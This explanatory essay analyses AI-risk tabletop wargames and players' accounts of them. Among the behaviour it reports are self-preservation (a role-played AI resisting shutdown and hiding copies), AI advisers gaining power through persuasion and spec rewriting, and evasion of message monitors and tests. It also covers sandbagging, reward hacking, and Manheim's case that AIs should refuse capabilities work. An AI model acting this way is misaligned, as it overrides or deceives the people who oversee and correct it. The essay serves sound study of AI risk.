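The games aren't independent either. They share a starting point, or a few versions of one, and a small team designed them. When one person facilitates several games, a tactic they consider hopeless will probably fail in all of them. Many players came on the recommendation of earlier players and may have heard what happened in previous games. Organisers also learn from each game and adjust the next.

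A standard correction for correlation between games divides the number of games, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between the results of any two games. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 games carry about as much information as 7.7 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to about 32%. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has published the data needed to estimate the correlation. Even this correction can be too small, because if every player overlooks the same move, it could be absent from 300 games as easily as from 30.

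All of these figures are also limited to how often people playing this exercise would do something. A real AI might do it far more or far less often, and playing more games wouldn't remove this limit.

Repeated games could teach more than they have so far. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes a framework that lets organisers adjust a game's starting conditions, change its numbers and introduce random events. If organisers changed one thing at a time and recorded the results, they could at least see which assumptions affected the ending. AI Futures Project has run variants of its exercise, including one with an unusually cautious and capable American government and one that gave those qualities to China. A single session of each can't separate the effect of the variant from the effect of its players.

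The organisers don't appear to have published a tally or a list of lessons since 2025. The launch post for AI Futures Project's new plan, *AI 2040*, gives no results from games, and the team wrote there that it hadn't decided what to do next. On its donation page, the team says it is developing tabletop exercises for decision-makers, so there may be more results to report.

The lack of numbers is odd because this group puts numbers on most things. Its members give a plan like the one in *AI 2040* a 5–20% chance of happening. Lifland even forecast how many views *AI 2027* would get on Twitter, and told Lawfare that the actual number was around the 70th or 75th percentile of his forecast.

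## What people who played the AIs reported

Most of what outsiders know about playing the AIs comes from three games. Two ran side by side at The Curve in November 2024, where Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, played the AIs in one group and Anton Troynikov, a technologist, played them in the other. Adler played a self-preserving AI in the third game and wrote about it in June 2025. Kulveit and Troynikov both reported on their games, but the most detailed account comes from Mowshowitz, who played the head of OpenAI in Kulveit's game. The description of Kulveit's game below is therefore mostly an opponent's view.

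### Two groups at The Curve

The conference was meant to bring together people worried about AI and people who saw it differently, including supporters of "effective accelerationism", who want AI developed as fast as possible. Mowshowitz had expected dramatic arguments but found mostly friendly disagreement. He called the wargame one of the weekend's two highlights.

His group played outdoors. He assumed that Sam Altman would have full control of OpenAI by 2026, and he tried to do what he thought Altman would do. Someone else played Donald Trump. Another participant played "NATO and US Allies" and kept joking about how those governments had made themselves mostly irrelevant.

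Mowshowitz gave OpenAI's alignment team more or less whatever it insisted on and took its warnings seriously, which he thought was, if anything, generous to the real Altman. He did no more than the team asked because he didn't think his character would have. The players also tried to raise their alignment concerns with the president, but the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and never answered. Mowshowitz liked how realistic this was.

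The game ended with a pause in AI development. Mowshowitz thought the pause was too weak to work by then, and that the AIs would presumably have prevented one strict enough to work. The outcome was still good because Kulveit's AIs had drawn "true morality". Mowshowitz thinks misaligned AIs are far more likely in such a scenario, even after some effort at alignment, and that the game would have ended badly one way or another if the AIs had been misaligned.

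The group played only once, so nobody tested that claim, but there is a decent argument for it. The human players couldn't see the AIs' goals. A misaligned AI would have had strong reason to act like the one Kulveit played until people depended on it, and people who saw the same behaviour would probably have made the same choices.

A made-up example shows how little the humans could have learned by watching. Suppose they start out thinking the AIs are 50% likely to be aligned. Aligned AIs always behave helpfully, and misaligned ones have a 95% chance of appearing helpful throughout. After seeing only helpful behaviour, the humans should raise their estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 51%. If they start at 10%, they should end at about 10.5%.

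The 95% figure is the weak point. An impatient AI player might reveal its intentions early, which would give the humans a reason to stop. A real AI might do the same, especially if its abilities were uneven.

Troynikov, who played the AIs in the other group, disagreed with most people at such conferences much more strongly than Mowshowitz did. Mowshowitz had found him maddening online but entirely reasonable in person. Such a player is useful in a field where most participants already share the organisers' worries. Mowshowitz linked to Troynikov's report but didn't describe the second group's goals, strategy or ending himself. Both groups played the same exercise at the same conference, but with different people in every role, so a different ending wouldn't show whether the AIs' goals or the people had caused it.

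Mowshowitz was keen to see people with more national security experience play. He had heard that the one time a somewhat similar group played, the game was "rather hopeful in key ways", and he wondered whether that would happen again.

### Why people handed over control

Mowshowitz learned mainly about the humans. Replying to Kulveit's summary of the game, he agreed that everyone would delegate to the AIs. The AIs wouldn't need to manipulate anyone beyond appearing helpful and aligned, because each player expects to lose if others delegate and they don't. He could see no way out unless everyone agreed not to delegate. He had expected some of this before the game, but was surprised by how strongly play was drawn towards people deciding to trust the AIs and accepting that everyone is finished if the AIs are misaligned.

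A simple model, with invented payoffs, shows how this can happen without any trickery by the AIs. Two equally matched companies each choose whether to keep control or hand it to their AIs. A company that hands over control beats one that doesn't. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The two companies' AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, and if they are misaligned, one company handing over control is enough to ruin things for both. Winning is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. A company can then expect the following:

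| The company's choice | If the rival keeps control | If the rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hand over, with AIs 70% likely to be aligned | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Hand over, with AIs 30% likely to be aligned | 0.30 | 0.15 |

At 70%, a company does better by handing over control whatever its rival does. Both therefore hand it over, and each gets 0.35 when it could have had 0.50. At 30%, a company prefers to keep control as long as its rival does. If it expects its rival to hand over control, it does the same, because 0.15 is better than nothing.

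An agreement to hold back is easier to keep when people distrust their AIs. If each company is 30% confident in its AI, it mainly needs to know that the other is complying. At 70%, it would gain by cheating even if it knew that, so the agreement would also need penalties. An AI that seems helpful can undermine an agreement just by making people more confident in it.

The model treats losing to a rival as no better than losing to the AIs. Suppose instead that coming second is worth 0.6. Keeping control alongside a rival that does the same is then worth 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6, so a company would have to be more than 80% sure it could trust its AIs before it wanted to hand over control while its rival kept it. If the rival had already handed over control, the company would still follow, because any disaster would happen anyway and following would at least give it a chance of winning.

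The AI player's job is easier when a president and several chief executives are going to offer the AIs power, because the player can be useful, wait and accept. A person can do that convincingly without being superintelligent. Games like Kulveit's may therefore show more about whether people hold back from giving AIs power than about how cunningly AIs could pursue it.

Players may also hand over control too readily, because they have only a few hours, want to see what happens, and don't have to live with the result. A real chief executive would have to get the decision past a board and lawyers, and could put it off for a quarter. But real companies would also have far more money at stake if they fell behind.

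### How to lose with an aligned AI

Kulveit's AIs wanted what was right, but Mowshowitz still thought the game could have gone badly. People usually think about how to rescue a situation in which the AIs are misaligned, either by turning it around or by recognising that they can't win and stopping in time. He concluded that they should also take care not to ruin a situation that would otherwise turn out well. They could ruin one by starting a war, for example, or by shutting down a trustworthy AI and leaving the lead to a worse one.

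How much weight this deserves depends, as he noted, on how many possible futures go well as long as nobody wrecks them. Call the chance of an aligned AI a. Let s be the chance that people avoid spoiling things when the AI is aligned, and r the chance that they rescue the situation when it isn't. Then:

P(good ending) = a × s + (1 − a) × r

Raising s by 10 percentage points increases the chance of a good ending by 0.1 × a, while raising r by the same amount increases it by 0.1 × (1 − a). The two gains are equal at a = 0.5, but at a = 0.1, getting better at rescuing bad situations helps nine times as much. Mowshowitz thinks misalignment is much more likely than alignment, so on his view avoiding blunders should come first only if it is much easier than rescuing bad situations. It may be easier, since governments have long practice at avoiding wars and nobody has experience recovering from a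 misaligned superintelligence.

One of his readers added that people who realise they can no longer win can still try to lose less badly. Some misaligned AIs might be spiteful as well as indifferent to people, or prone to fighting other AIs, and those cases would be especially worth preventing. The reader accepted that this only helps if people can tell which defeats would be worse. It would also require early planning, because people may no longer be able to change the AIs by the time they know they have lost.

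Mowshowitz considers the timing of superhuman persuasion important, but he also thinks the AIs needn't manipulate anyone. These views are consistent if persuasion matters mainly when people resist. AIs might need it to talk a government out of a pause, but not to accept a job that someone offers them.

The same reader cited an older exchange about the limits of persuasion. The blogger nostalgebraist had doubted that an AI could do better than history's most successful cult leaders, for instance by starting a "super-cult" that attracted people who would never normally join a cult. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the most extreme case so far is the limit. Someone in ancient Athens who had never known weather colder than about 40°F would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could be colder. He also argued that some people do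 outdo the most successful cult leaders, but we call them dictators or founders of religions.

Alexander's examples support a higher limit on persuasion, but they don't show that anyone can reach it quickly. Alexander says Hitler took about ten years to go from nothing to dictator. A turn in the exercise covers a few months at most, so a facilitator who lets an AI win over a government in one turn is also assuming it works much faster than any of these people did. An AI that can hold millions of conversations at once might work that fast, but the historical cases provide no evidence of that.

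### Adler's game

Adler used to research AI safety at OpenAI and now works independently. The organisers of his session picked people to play characters with influence over AI and asked them to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. The group hoped to reach a peaceful ending, or at least to learn something if it failed. Adler played an AI role, which he thought might be the most interesting one and which could easily make a peaceful ending less likely.

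He later told Fortune that the session took about five hours, which allows at most ten half-hour rounds, or fewer if it included a briefing. He found it hard to play something smarter than himself, and the gap between them widened every round.

Kulveit's AIs might have accepted a shutdown if they thought it was right, but an AI with the goals Adler drew would have had to resist or, preferably, keep anyone from suggesting it. This difference would be hard for other players to see until someone proposed to replace, retrain or switch off the AI, which worried people are likely to do.

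Adler has explained why resistance of this kind could be hard to undo. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, he addressed the common question of why people couldn't simply unplug a misbehaving AI (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He said that an AI might break out of its developer's computers first, and the company would then be turning off a data centre the AI had already left. Getting a copy out early is an obvious plan for a character that values survival above everything else, but if it is caught trying, the humans may turn against it while they can still win.

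### A second AI at the table

Adler told Fortune that he was surprised to learn, partway through his game, that another participant was playing an AI on China's side. He came away thinking that the main struggle over advanced AI might be between AIs, with people on the sidelines.

A player in the role of a self-preserving AI might worry more about a rival AI than about humans. The AI can be patient with humans because they depend on it more every round. A rival AI also improves every round, may notice things that people miss, and may have its own reasons for wanting the player's AI gone. Even a weaker AI could be dangerous, and Adler made the same point about countries on the podcast. He doesn't think "race" is the right word for the competition between the United States and China, because neither can win for good by crossing a line first, the way a player wins Connect Four by getting four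 in a row. The United States could stay ahead forever and still face a Chinese AI strong enough to do serious damage to its infrastructure.

Two AIs could also agree to leave each other alone while each gained influence over its own government. Each government would see only that its AI was successfully holding off the enemy's. Such a quiet deal might be worse for the humans than open conflict, which would at least give them a warning and perhaps an ally.

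Kulveit played all the AIs in his group, so he could stage a quarrel between two of them, but he always knew both AIs' goals and couldn't be surprised by either. Adler could be surprised because someone else made the other AI's decisions. But the organisers had chosen to give that AI a separate player. Their game made a struggle between AIs possible and vivid, but it didn't show that one is likely.

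AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) later explored such a struggle in a story. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dominates the American industry. The new story gives it two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind going into 2027, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The story fits Adler's conclusion but doesn't independently support it, because a member of the same team ran his game.

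A one-month lead may also be larger than it sounds. If AI has tripled the pace of research, a company a month behind is missing about three months of progress at the old pace, or about ten months if research is ten times faster. How evenly matched rival AIs are therefore depends on the pace of research as well as the length of the lead, and an exercise with two AI players has to settle how evenly matched they are before its outcome can show much about who would win.

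### Reading the AIs' messages

After the game, Adler advised monitoring the messages that AI agents send one another. To work together against people, separate AIs need to communicate unless each can guess what the others will do. A company that keeps and checks those messages has a chance of finding out in time.

Reading the AIs' messages would be a partial defence. A large company's AIs might exchange far more text than people could read, so other AIs would have to do most of the checking, and those could share the goals of the AIs they were checking. The messages might also carry a hidden meaning. Copies of one AI might hardly need to communicate, since each could predict what the others would do from what it would do itself. And no American company could read what a Chinese AI wrote on Chinese computers, although it could watch for messages that passed through its own.

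The usual setup, in which one person plays every copy of an AI, tends to hide this problem from the players. The copies coordinate perfectly inside that person's head, so the safety team has nothing to intercept. Two AI players at least have to whisper to each other or pass a note to the facilitator. To test Adler's advice, a group could give each AI a separate player and let the company's safety lead read a sample of the notes those players exchange.

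### How much the game changed Adler's mind

The title of Adler's account claims that the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. His earlier writing helps to show which of his conclusions were new. Adler (2025), in *Clear-Eyed AI*, his newsletter, published the account on 24 June and had already covered much of the same ground:

- On 4 April, he urged AI companies to monitor how they use AI internally. They were relying on their own models to secure the systems those models run on, and he wanted them to watch for signs of deception.
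- On 22 May, he argued that the United States and China would have to contain each other's AI and verify what the other was doing, because their competition was harder than a race.
- On 11 June, he asked whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down, and warned that a survival instinct in AI would be dangerous.

He was writing about AI that puts itself first less than two weeks before he published his account of playing one. The advice to monitor messages between agents extends a recommendation he made in April. The idea of a struggle between AIs is therefore the most likely to reflect a real change of mind. The publication date doesn't establish when he played, though, so the game could have come before some of these posts.

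The idea did not displace his other concerns. In September, he told Frazier that he thinks about three big questions: whether countries will come into conflict over AI, how to keep control of it and prevent its worst uses, and what will happen to work and human purpose if all that goes well. He didn't list a struggle between AIs separately, although it could be part of the first two.

Adler and Mowshowitz agree most closely about the humans. Adler said on the podcast that no AI company has the safety practices it would choose without competitors "nipping at their heels". A company that slows down to solve a safety problem can't be sure that others will too, and it fears that losing its lead would also mean losing its influence over how things go. Adler calls the result "regretful racing", in which each side might prefer that everyone slowed down but decides to race because it controls only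 its own actions. Mowshowitz saw players reason in much the same way about handing control to the AIs.

Adler would deal with this through treaties that set minimum safeguards, ideally ones each side can verify. He cited agreements on biological weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents for countries accepting limits they might not choose alone. In the model above, verification would be enough for companies that distrust their AIs, but companies that trust theirs would also need to face a penalty for cheating. The pause in Kulveit's game came late and, in Mowshowitz's judgement, was too loose to hold. A treaty like Adler's would have to be in place while humans could still enforce it.

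Adler had worked on AI safety for years before he played, and Mowshowitz had long written about the risk of AI killing everyone. It is unsurprising that they agreed with the organisers, and their agreement is weak evidence of what an ordinary official would conclude from playing. The things they didn't expect are more informative. Mowshowitz was surprised by how strong the pull towards trusting the AIs was, and Adler was surprised by the other AI.

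## What players who faced the AIs reported

Thomas Kwa has played in two of the AI Futures Project's games, and he wrote notes comparing them on the day of the second. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he describes himself as a main author of a much-discussed paper on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, published by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. He played under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what happened but not who was there, and he keeps his own role secret. He refers to the AI player in the third person, which suggests but doesn't prove that he had another role.

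### A cautious America and a cautious China

The first game resembled "Plan A", AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040*. The American government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, "Optimal China", China had the worried and competent government. It considered an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI equally unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

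Kwa explains the difference by what each country could offer the other. If the United States refuses a deal, it will probably win the race, with some risk of an AI takeover. China will probably lose the race, so in Plan A it was glad to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, where China was the cautious one, it had nothing of similar value to offer, because a leading United States that doesn't mind the risk already expects to get nearly everything.

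As a made-up example, suppose the United States has a 90% chance of beating China, an AI takeover would leave both with nothing, and a pause is safe. If American leaders think a race has a 50% chance of ending in takeover, they would value racing at 0.9 × 0.5, or 45% of the future. China's 10% chance of winning is worth at most 10% to it. Any deal that gives the United States between 45% and 90% is therefore better for both countries than racing.

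If American leaders ignore the risk of takeover, racing is worth 90% to them, and they won't pause for less. A desperate China could still get a pause by accepting 5 or 10%, but the China in this game refused to live under American dominance. If it held out for 30%, the United States could get no more than 70% and would keep racing. On these numbers, both China's demands and American indifference to takeover risk contributed to the deadlock. China would have to raise its chance of winning the race to 30% before the two could agree. Kwa thought China would be in a difficult position even if it put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power.

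Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that Chinese AI progress largely follows from American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. A worried American president can therefore achieve a good deal before China agrees to anything, while a worried Chinese leader who stopped research at home would mostly fall further behind. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

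He was less ready to call the second game hopeless. He thought China could have played more boldly, and wanted to try again to see whether it could win by pushing hard for a deal early on. According to Kwa's notes, this was difficult in practice because play began only about nine months before superintelligence. China had only a few turns to recognise the danger, find allies and change the mind of a government that was winning.

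A bolder China could also have made racing less attractive to the United States, most obviously by threatening Taiwan's chip factories. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, a November 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz recalled Mowshowitz asking why those factories were still standing if China's leaders expected AGI as soon as Western AI leaders do. Mowshowitz's answer was that China's leaders didn't yet believe it in their gut. The government in Optimal China did. Labenz's guest, the journalist Robert Wright, added that American export controls make the threat more credible, because a country that can't buy the best chips loses less if the factories are destroyed.

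The missile strikes on data centres in Kwa's second game made Taiwan even more valuable, because destroying existing chips makes new ones more important. If a month of Taiwanese production normally adds 3% to the world's computing power, and strikes destroy four fifths of what exists, the same month's production adds 15%. Kwa noted that the same thing could happen without strikes if a new kind of AI needed a new kind of chip.

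Whether the humans "won easily" also depends on where the game stops. They won the first game because they managed to pause, but a pause still has to hold, and people have to use the time well. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt something like Plan A. He isn't sure a decade would be long enough to solve alignment, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be without help from trustworthy AIs. By his estimate, a game that ends with a successful pause should count as somewhat less than a full win.

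### Power through advice

Kwa came away thinking that AIs could in effect take over the world by persuasion quite early in a game, when they were very persuasive but not yet superhumanly so. The takeover he describes begins with AI advisers. Past a certain level of AI ability, everyone who matters strategically needs one, for much the same competitive reason that players in Mowshowitz's game felt they had to delegate.

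The AI advisers then use whatever conflicts the humans already have. If a chief executive is fighting her board, for example, an AI that advises both can help whichever side will give it more freedom, and the side that wins may even be grateful.

In the last step, Kwa considers an AI that has the wrong goals but still follows its spec and is "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Such an AI can still become dangerous while obeying every version of its spec. The people who write the spec now take advice from the AI, and they could gradually rewrite the document to reflect what the AI values.

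Suppose the spec requires a person to approve any military use of the AI. During a crisis, the president's AI adviser points out that approvals take six hours. The president asks the company to allow an exception for emergencies, and a month later the adviser helps draft the definition of an emergency. Each change has a sensible reason, nobody has to believe anything false, and the AI has broken no rule.

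The AI adviser can get its way on most decisions without winning every argument. If each of 20 decisions has a 50% chance of going the AI's way when it says nothing, it has a 41% chance of getting its way in more than half of them. If good advice raises the chance for each decision to 60%, that figure rises to 76%. This assumes that the decisions are independent, but in practice an early success could make later ones easier by giving the AI access to more people or removing somebody who distrusted it.

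The American companies in Optimal China tested their AI but missed its tendency to seek power. They tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI's ethical limits already prevented, so it could pass the tests and still seek power.

Kwa knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, which he blamed on the difficulty of building realistic environments. A tester can put a password file in front of an AI and see whether it steals the password. To catch the behaviour seen in this game, the tester would need something closer to a working government, with rival officials who consult the AI for months. Even then, a single helpful briefing would look the same whether the AI wanted influence or only wanted to help. Kwa wrote that he wasn't sure what to do about this.

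He did suggest giving more weight to a broader kind of corrigibility, in which AIs avoid having undue influence over their users. Such an AI might refuse to advise anyone on changes to its own spec. But an adviser is useful largely because of its influence. A president whose AI lays out the options but won't recommend one may envy a rival whose AI recommends freely, and competition was why the advisers were brought in.

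Kwa also doubts whether real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. A player who has heard that the AI is a brilliant persuader may go along with it for the sake of realism, and a facilitator can rule that an official gives in. Research on how well AI persuades people is relevant here, but the game can't settle the question. Kwa's case for caution requires only that an AI could both follow its spec and be highly persuasive.

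### A war that gave the AI an army

Labenz was in the other group at The Curve, in which Troynikov played the AIs. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described at length how the game looked from the human side. He played the AI companies' safety teams, the public and the press, while others played the president, Congress, OpenAI and its competitors. His game opened in 2027 with an AI that could do the work of an ordinary office employee. Mowshowitz gives a date one year earlier for the version they played. By the end of 2027 in Labenz's game, the AIs were more powerful than people.

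Troynikov told Labenz that the safety tests had found no major red flags, although the AIs sometimes behaved in ways nobody could explain. This didn't reassure Labenz. Because progress was so fast and an AI could, at least in principle, hide its goals during testing, he couldn't think of any experiment that would persuade him to approve going on at full speed. He demanded speed limits instead, but the player in charge of OpenAI refused because China might catch up.

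Labenz then split his own character into two groups. Some of the safety staff resigned and went to Congress and the public, while others stayed because the tests really had gone well. Congress set up a committee that did little. The public protested, and some people bombed data centres. Labenz's role required him to invent the public's reaction, and he thought it might only have made things worse.

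China, meanwhile, could see that it was a step behind and would soon have no options left. War broke out over Taiwan. Each player estimated the odds of victory, and the average, about 50–50, set the odds for a dice roll. That was far from the decisive American advantage that some advocates of racing expect. As the fighting went on, the AI told the president that it would win the war if he gave it control of the military. The president felt he had no choice. The AI then gained such a clear advantage that China accepted a face-saving peace. The players learned only at the end that the AI was benign.

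Labenz's account fits Kwa's point about human conflicts, except that the AI had no bad intentions. The president was losing patience with a war that neither side was clearly winning, and could turn to a general who promised victory. These events would have been close to ideal for an AI that wanted power. As in Kulveit's group, the humans might well have made the same choices with a misaligned AI.

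The war is also an example of what a trailing China might do if it has nothing to offer, though it is a terrible option. In Labenz's game, China acted boldly and lost ships, chip factories were wrecked, and the United States ended up further ahead than before. Kokotajlo had in mind a different kind of boldness, an early push for a deal, which would at least have come before China was desperate.

### The shutdown in Washington

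In a game played in Washington, D.C., the AI made no effort to seem harmless, according to David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has been arguing about AI risk for more than 12 years. He describes the game in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post from his newsletter, *The Real AI*. The post is probably from 2026, because he had played about a year earlier and the exercise drew on *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. He remembers a room full of well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials.

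The AI went openly rogue, which Krueger calls the biggest warning the players could have hoped for. In response, governments shut the AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers around the world, so Krueger concluded that the players had lost.

When the players assessed their position at the end, they largely agreed that the surviving AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power, perhaps by tricking people, hacking into systems or using some method they hadn't thought of. This was a forecast by a well-informed group and may be right, but they didn't play it out. They never had to decide where the AI would get its next thousand chips, who would notice the electricity use, or what governments that had just unplugged the world's servers would do if they found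 a trace of it.

In a comment on another discussion, Krueger wrote that people can't stop a loose rogue AI from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain all its copies. Finding every copy would be hard. If investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, they have about a 60% chance of finding all of 10 copies. The chance falls to about 8% for 50 copies, and an AI with a few months' notice would have good reason to make that many.

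It is harder to say how dangerous one surviving copy would be. A powerful AI may need many specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and the shutdown had removed most of them. In a related argument among readers of the launch post for *AI 2040*, one expected researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another thought small laboratories were unlikely to manage it, because by that reader's estimate about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the second reader is right, the AI in Washington might have survived for a long time without being able to do much.

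The shutdown also removed any AIs that might have fought the rogue one. A player of Optimal China counted AI factions by their computing power. By that measure, a copy on a few computers would normally be negligible, but after a complete shutdown it accounts for nearly all the advanced AI still running. Krueger thinks this was one of the players' problems. They behaved as though they had unlimited time to build AIs they could understand and control.

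Keeping the other AIs on would also have been risky. If they had been trained the same way as the rogue one, they might have shared its goals and sided with it. Krueger adds that even trustworthy AIs might need freedom to act at superhuman speed to beat a superintelligence, which could mean handing the whole "war effort" over to them. He asks whether people would then have to keep building ever more powerful AIs indefinitely in case another rogue was hiding.

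He contrasts this with the strategy-stealing assumption, an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. As Krueger summarises it, if people solve alignment, their AIs can fight for control just as hard as rogue AIs can, so the result would depend mainly on which side had more resources. Krueger is unconvinced, partly because the argument seems to assume that an aligned AI never has to worry about its own creations going rogue. The Washington players couldn't have relied on it anyway, because they had no AIs they knew to be aligned.

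In an extract on Reletter's directory page for the newsletter *The Real AI*, Krueger warns that humanity's largest project could turn out to be a race to destroy itself. His story of a defeat caused by stopping too late fits a case for stopping early, so his opinions matter when weighing it. However, he reports that the group largely shared the verdict, and he freely mentions the players' own mistake about the other AIs.

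### What could explain the different endings

The four games ended as follows:

| Game | The AIs | What people did | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Goals not given in Kwa's notes | Paused under American leadership | Humans won easily |
| Optimal China | Power-seeking within ethical limits | Failed to agree on a pause | AIs won easily |
| Troynikov's group at The Curve | Benign | Fought a war and gave the AI the military | Good for humans |
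| Washington | Openly rogue | Shut AI down worldwide after a few months | Players agreed they had lost |

People stopped AI development in both Plan A and Washington, yet the Plan A group called the result an easy win and the Washington group called it a defeat. The most natural explanation is timing, since a pause before an AI escapes leaves people in control of every copy, while a shutdown afterwards leaves the most dangerous copy running. The AIs may also have had different goals, and the facilitators may have disagreed about what an AI can do from a few hidden computers. A stricter group could have asked the Plan A players whether a copy had escaped before the pause, and counted that game as a loss.

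Kwa's two games make a better comparison because the organisers deliberately changed which government was cautious, but they are still very little evidence by themselves. A human victory followed by an AI victory was certain if that change completely determined who won, and had a one-in-four chance if each game was a coin toss. The results can therefore favour Kwa's explanation over pure luck by a factor of four at most.

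The results give no reason to prefer that explanation to some others. The AI player drew new goals for the second game, so a harmless AI in the first game and a power-hungry one in the second would explain the results equally well. So would a more skilful AI player in the second game, or a Chinese player who was too timid, which is roughly what Kokotajlo thought.

More games would help, though not quickly. If a group played three games with a cautious America and three with a cautious China, and three of the six ended well, there would be a 1-in-20 chance that the good endings were exactly the three with a cautious America, even if the choice of country made no difference. Testing four differences with two options each, such as the cautious country, the AI's goals, the starting date and the AI player, takes 16 games to cover every combination once. At four hours each, that is 64 hours of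 play, not counting repeat games to see how much the dice matter. Other groups could share the work if they had the same rules, and a commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* has asked Kokotajlo's team to release them.

Kwa's bargaining argument doesn't depend on this kind of count. Anyone can directly examine its assumptions, which are that the United States has a large lead, that its leaders don't fear a takeover and that China has no credible threat. The game put people in those positions and let them look for a way out, but they didn't find one in the time they had. If Kokotajlo gets his rematch, the organisers could learn more by giving the AI the same goals and changing only how boldly China plays.

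## Games in which the AIs refused to build successors

In what appear to be three other games, the AI itself held progress back, whereas humans chose the pauses in Plan A and at The Curve. People who knew of these games described them in comments on David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which he posted to LessWrong and his own newsletter. Manheim argues that AI systems with any freedom to choose their research should refuse work that makes AI more powerful and do only work that makes it safer. He wrote much of the essay for near-future AIs, in case they listen to reason when humans won't.

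Manheim argues that an AI that helps with this work is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will discard it once the replacement is ready. The company will also try to give the new system the company's goals. The attempt will probably fail, but the new system's goals are still unlikely to match those of the AI that helped build it.

### Three recollections

The first report is a one-sentence comment whose writer refers to "our tabletop exercises", so was presumably one of the organisers. All the AIs in the game were misaligned, and they "basically refused to FOOM" (slang for an AI improving itself at runaway speed) because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences that would result. The comment leaves out how many people played the AIs and what the companies did about the refusal.

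Another commenter had heard about a game in which the Western AI was aligned but the other players didn't know it. Whenever the Western side tried to get the AI to show its full abilities, its player declared that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its real ability). The other Western players were horrified and assumed the AI was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player said something like, "I was ensuring a smooth transition to a post-AGI world."

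Sandbagging usually depends on secrecy, so announcing it is odd. The AI may have told people openly what it was doing. Or the player may have been stating a move aloud, as players in tabletop exercises do, in which case the others were reacting to something their characters couldn't have known.

In the third story, told by someone who attended one of the AI 2027 games, the Trump administration and its allies had taken over the leading company. The American AI refused to do any more capabilities work until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage Chinese progress, because the race with China was continuing. The AI wanted what its model spec described, including a flourishing human future, but didn't trust the new leadership to want the same. As mentioned earlier, a participant found this game's starting mix of spec-following and reward hacking unrealistically optimistic.

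These are brief recollections in a comment thread, and the sandbagging story is second-hand. None includes a date or the game's outcome.

### The AI's own alignment problem

The misaligned AIs in the first game had roughly the worry about their successors that many people have about AI. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The AI has goals that it wants to see achieved.
2. A more capable successor may not share those goals.
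3. The AI can't make sure that it will.

If all three are true, an AI that builds a successor risks creating something stronger than itself with different goals. The argument doesn't depend on the AI caring about people.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest version of this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He takes the standard case for fearing advanced AI as given and applies it to an AI deciding whether to build a better one. A commenter on Manheim's essay linked to a 2023 version of the paper.

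The argument depends on goals that some AIs might not have. A pure reward hacker, for instance, has no stake in its successor. So the AI in the third game must have refused because it cared about its spec, since its reward hacking gave it no reason to refuse. Manheim accepts that an AI might value faster progress for its own sake, or be content to disappear if it expected a future it liked. But he warns that humans could lose control without any particular AI gaining it, and that unrestrained competition could be almost as bad for AIs as for people.

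A commenter suggested that mistreatment could also make an AI reckless. If a company deletes its old models, an AI that expects to be deleted has less to lose by taking the risk of building a successor.

Salib illustrates the second premise with paper clips. Suppose a company trains an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, and the AI comes to care about bending metal because bending earned the rewards. The company then trains a stronger AI with the same rewards. The new AI finds that casting the clips is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The company gets more paper clips, but the first AI now has a powerful competitor for the metal.

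Something similar has happened in a much simpler system. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual world that always had fewer keys than chests. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of the keys. It had learned to value keys as well as chests.

An AI could try to avoid this by copying itself exactly, but Salib doesn't think that is safe either. Training mostly rewards an AI for what it does itself, so it may want to be the one doing the task. A copy with the same self-centred goal would be a competitor. Better hardware carries less risk, but if the AI needed a chip factory, it would have trouble hiding the factory.

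One commenter on Manheim's essay thought an AI as good at research as a top human could find ways to improve while keeping its values more or less intact. It might design its own course of study, much as a person keeps learning through life. The methods that produced it would also be known to work for an AI like it, so similar methods might well produce a similar AI. This objection is stronger when an AI improves itself gradually than when a company trains a new system from scratch. The commenter still thought AIs should refuse.

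Improving the AI gradually is also risky, because if an upgrade changed its goals, the upgraded AI would want to keep the new ones and wouldn't agree to go back. A discussion of a shorter version of Salib's paper raises this problem and suggests that the AI might need to understand its own network well enough to predict the change.

### Learning to align a successor

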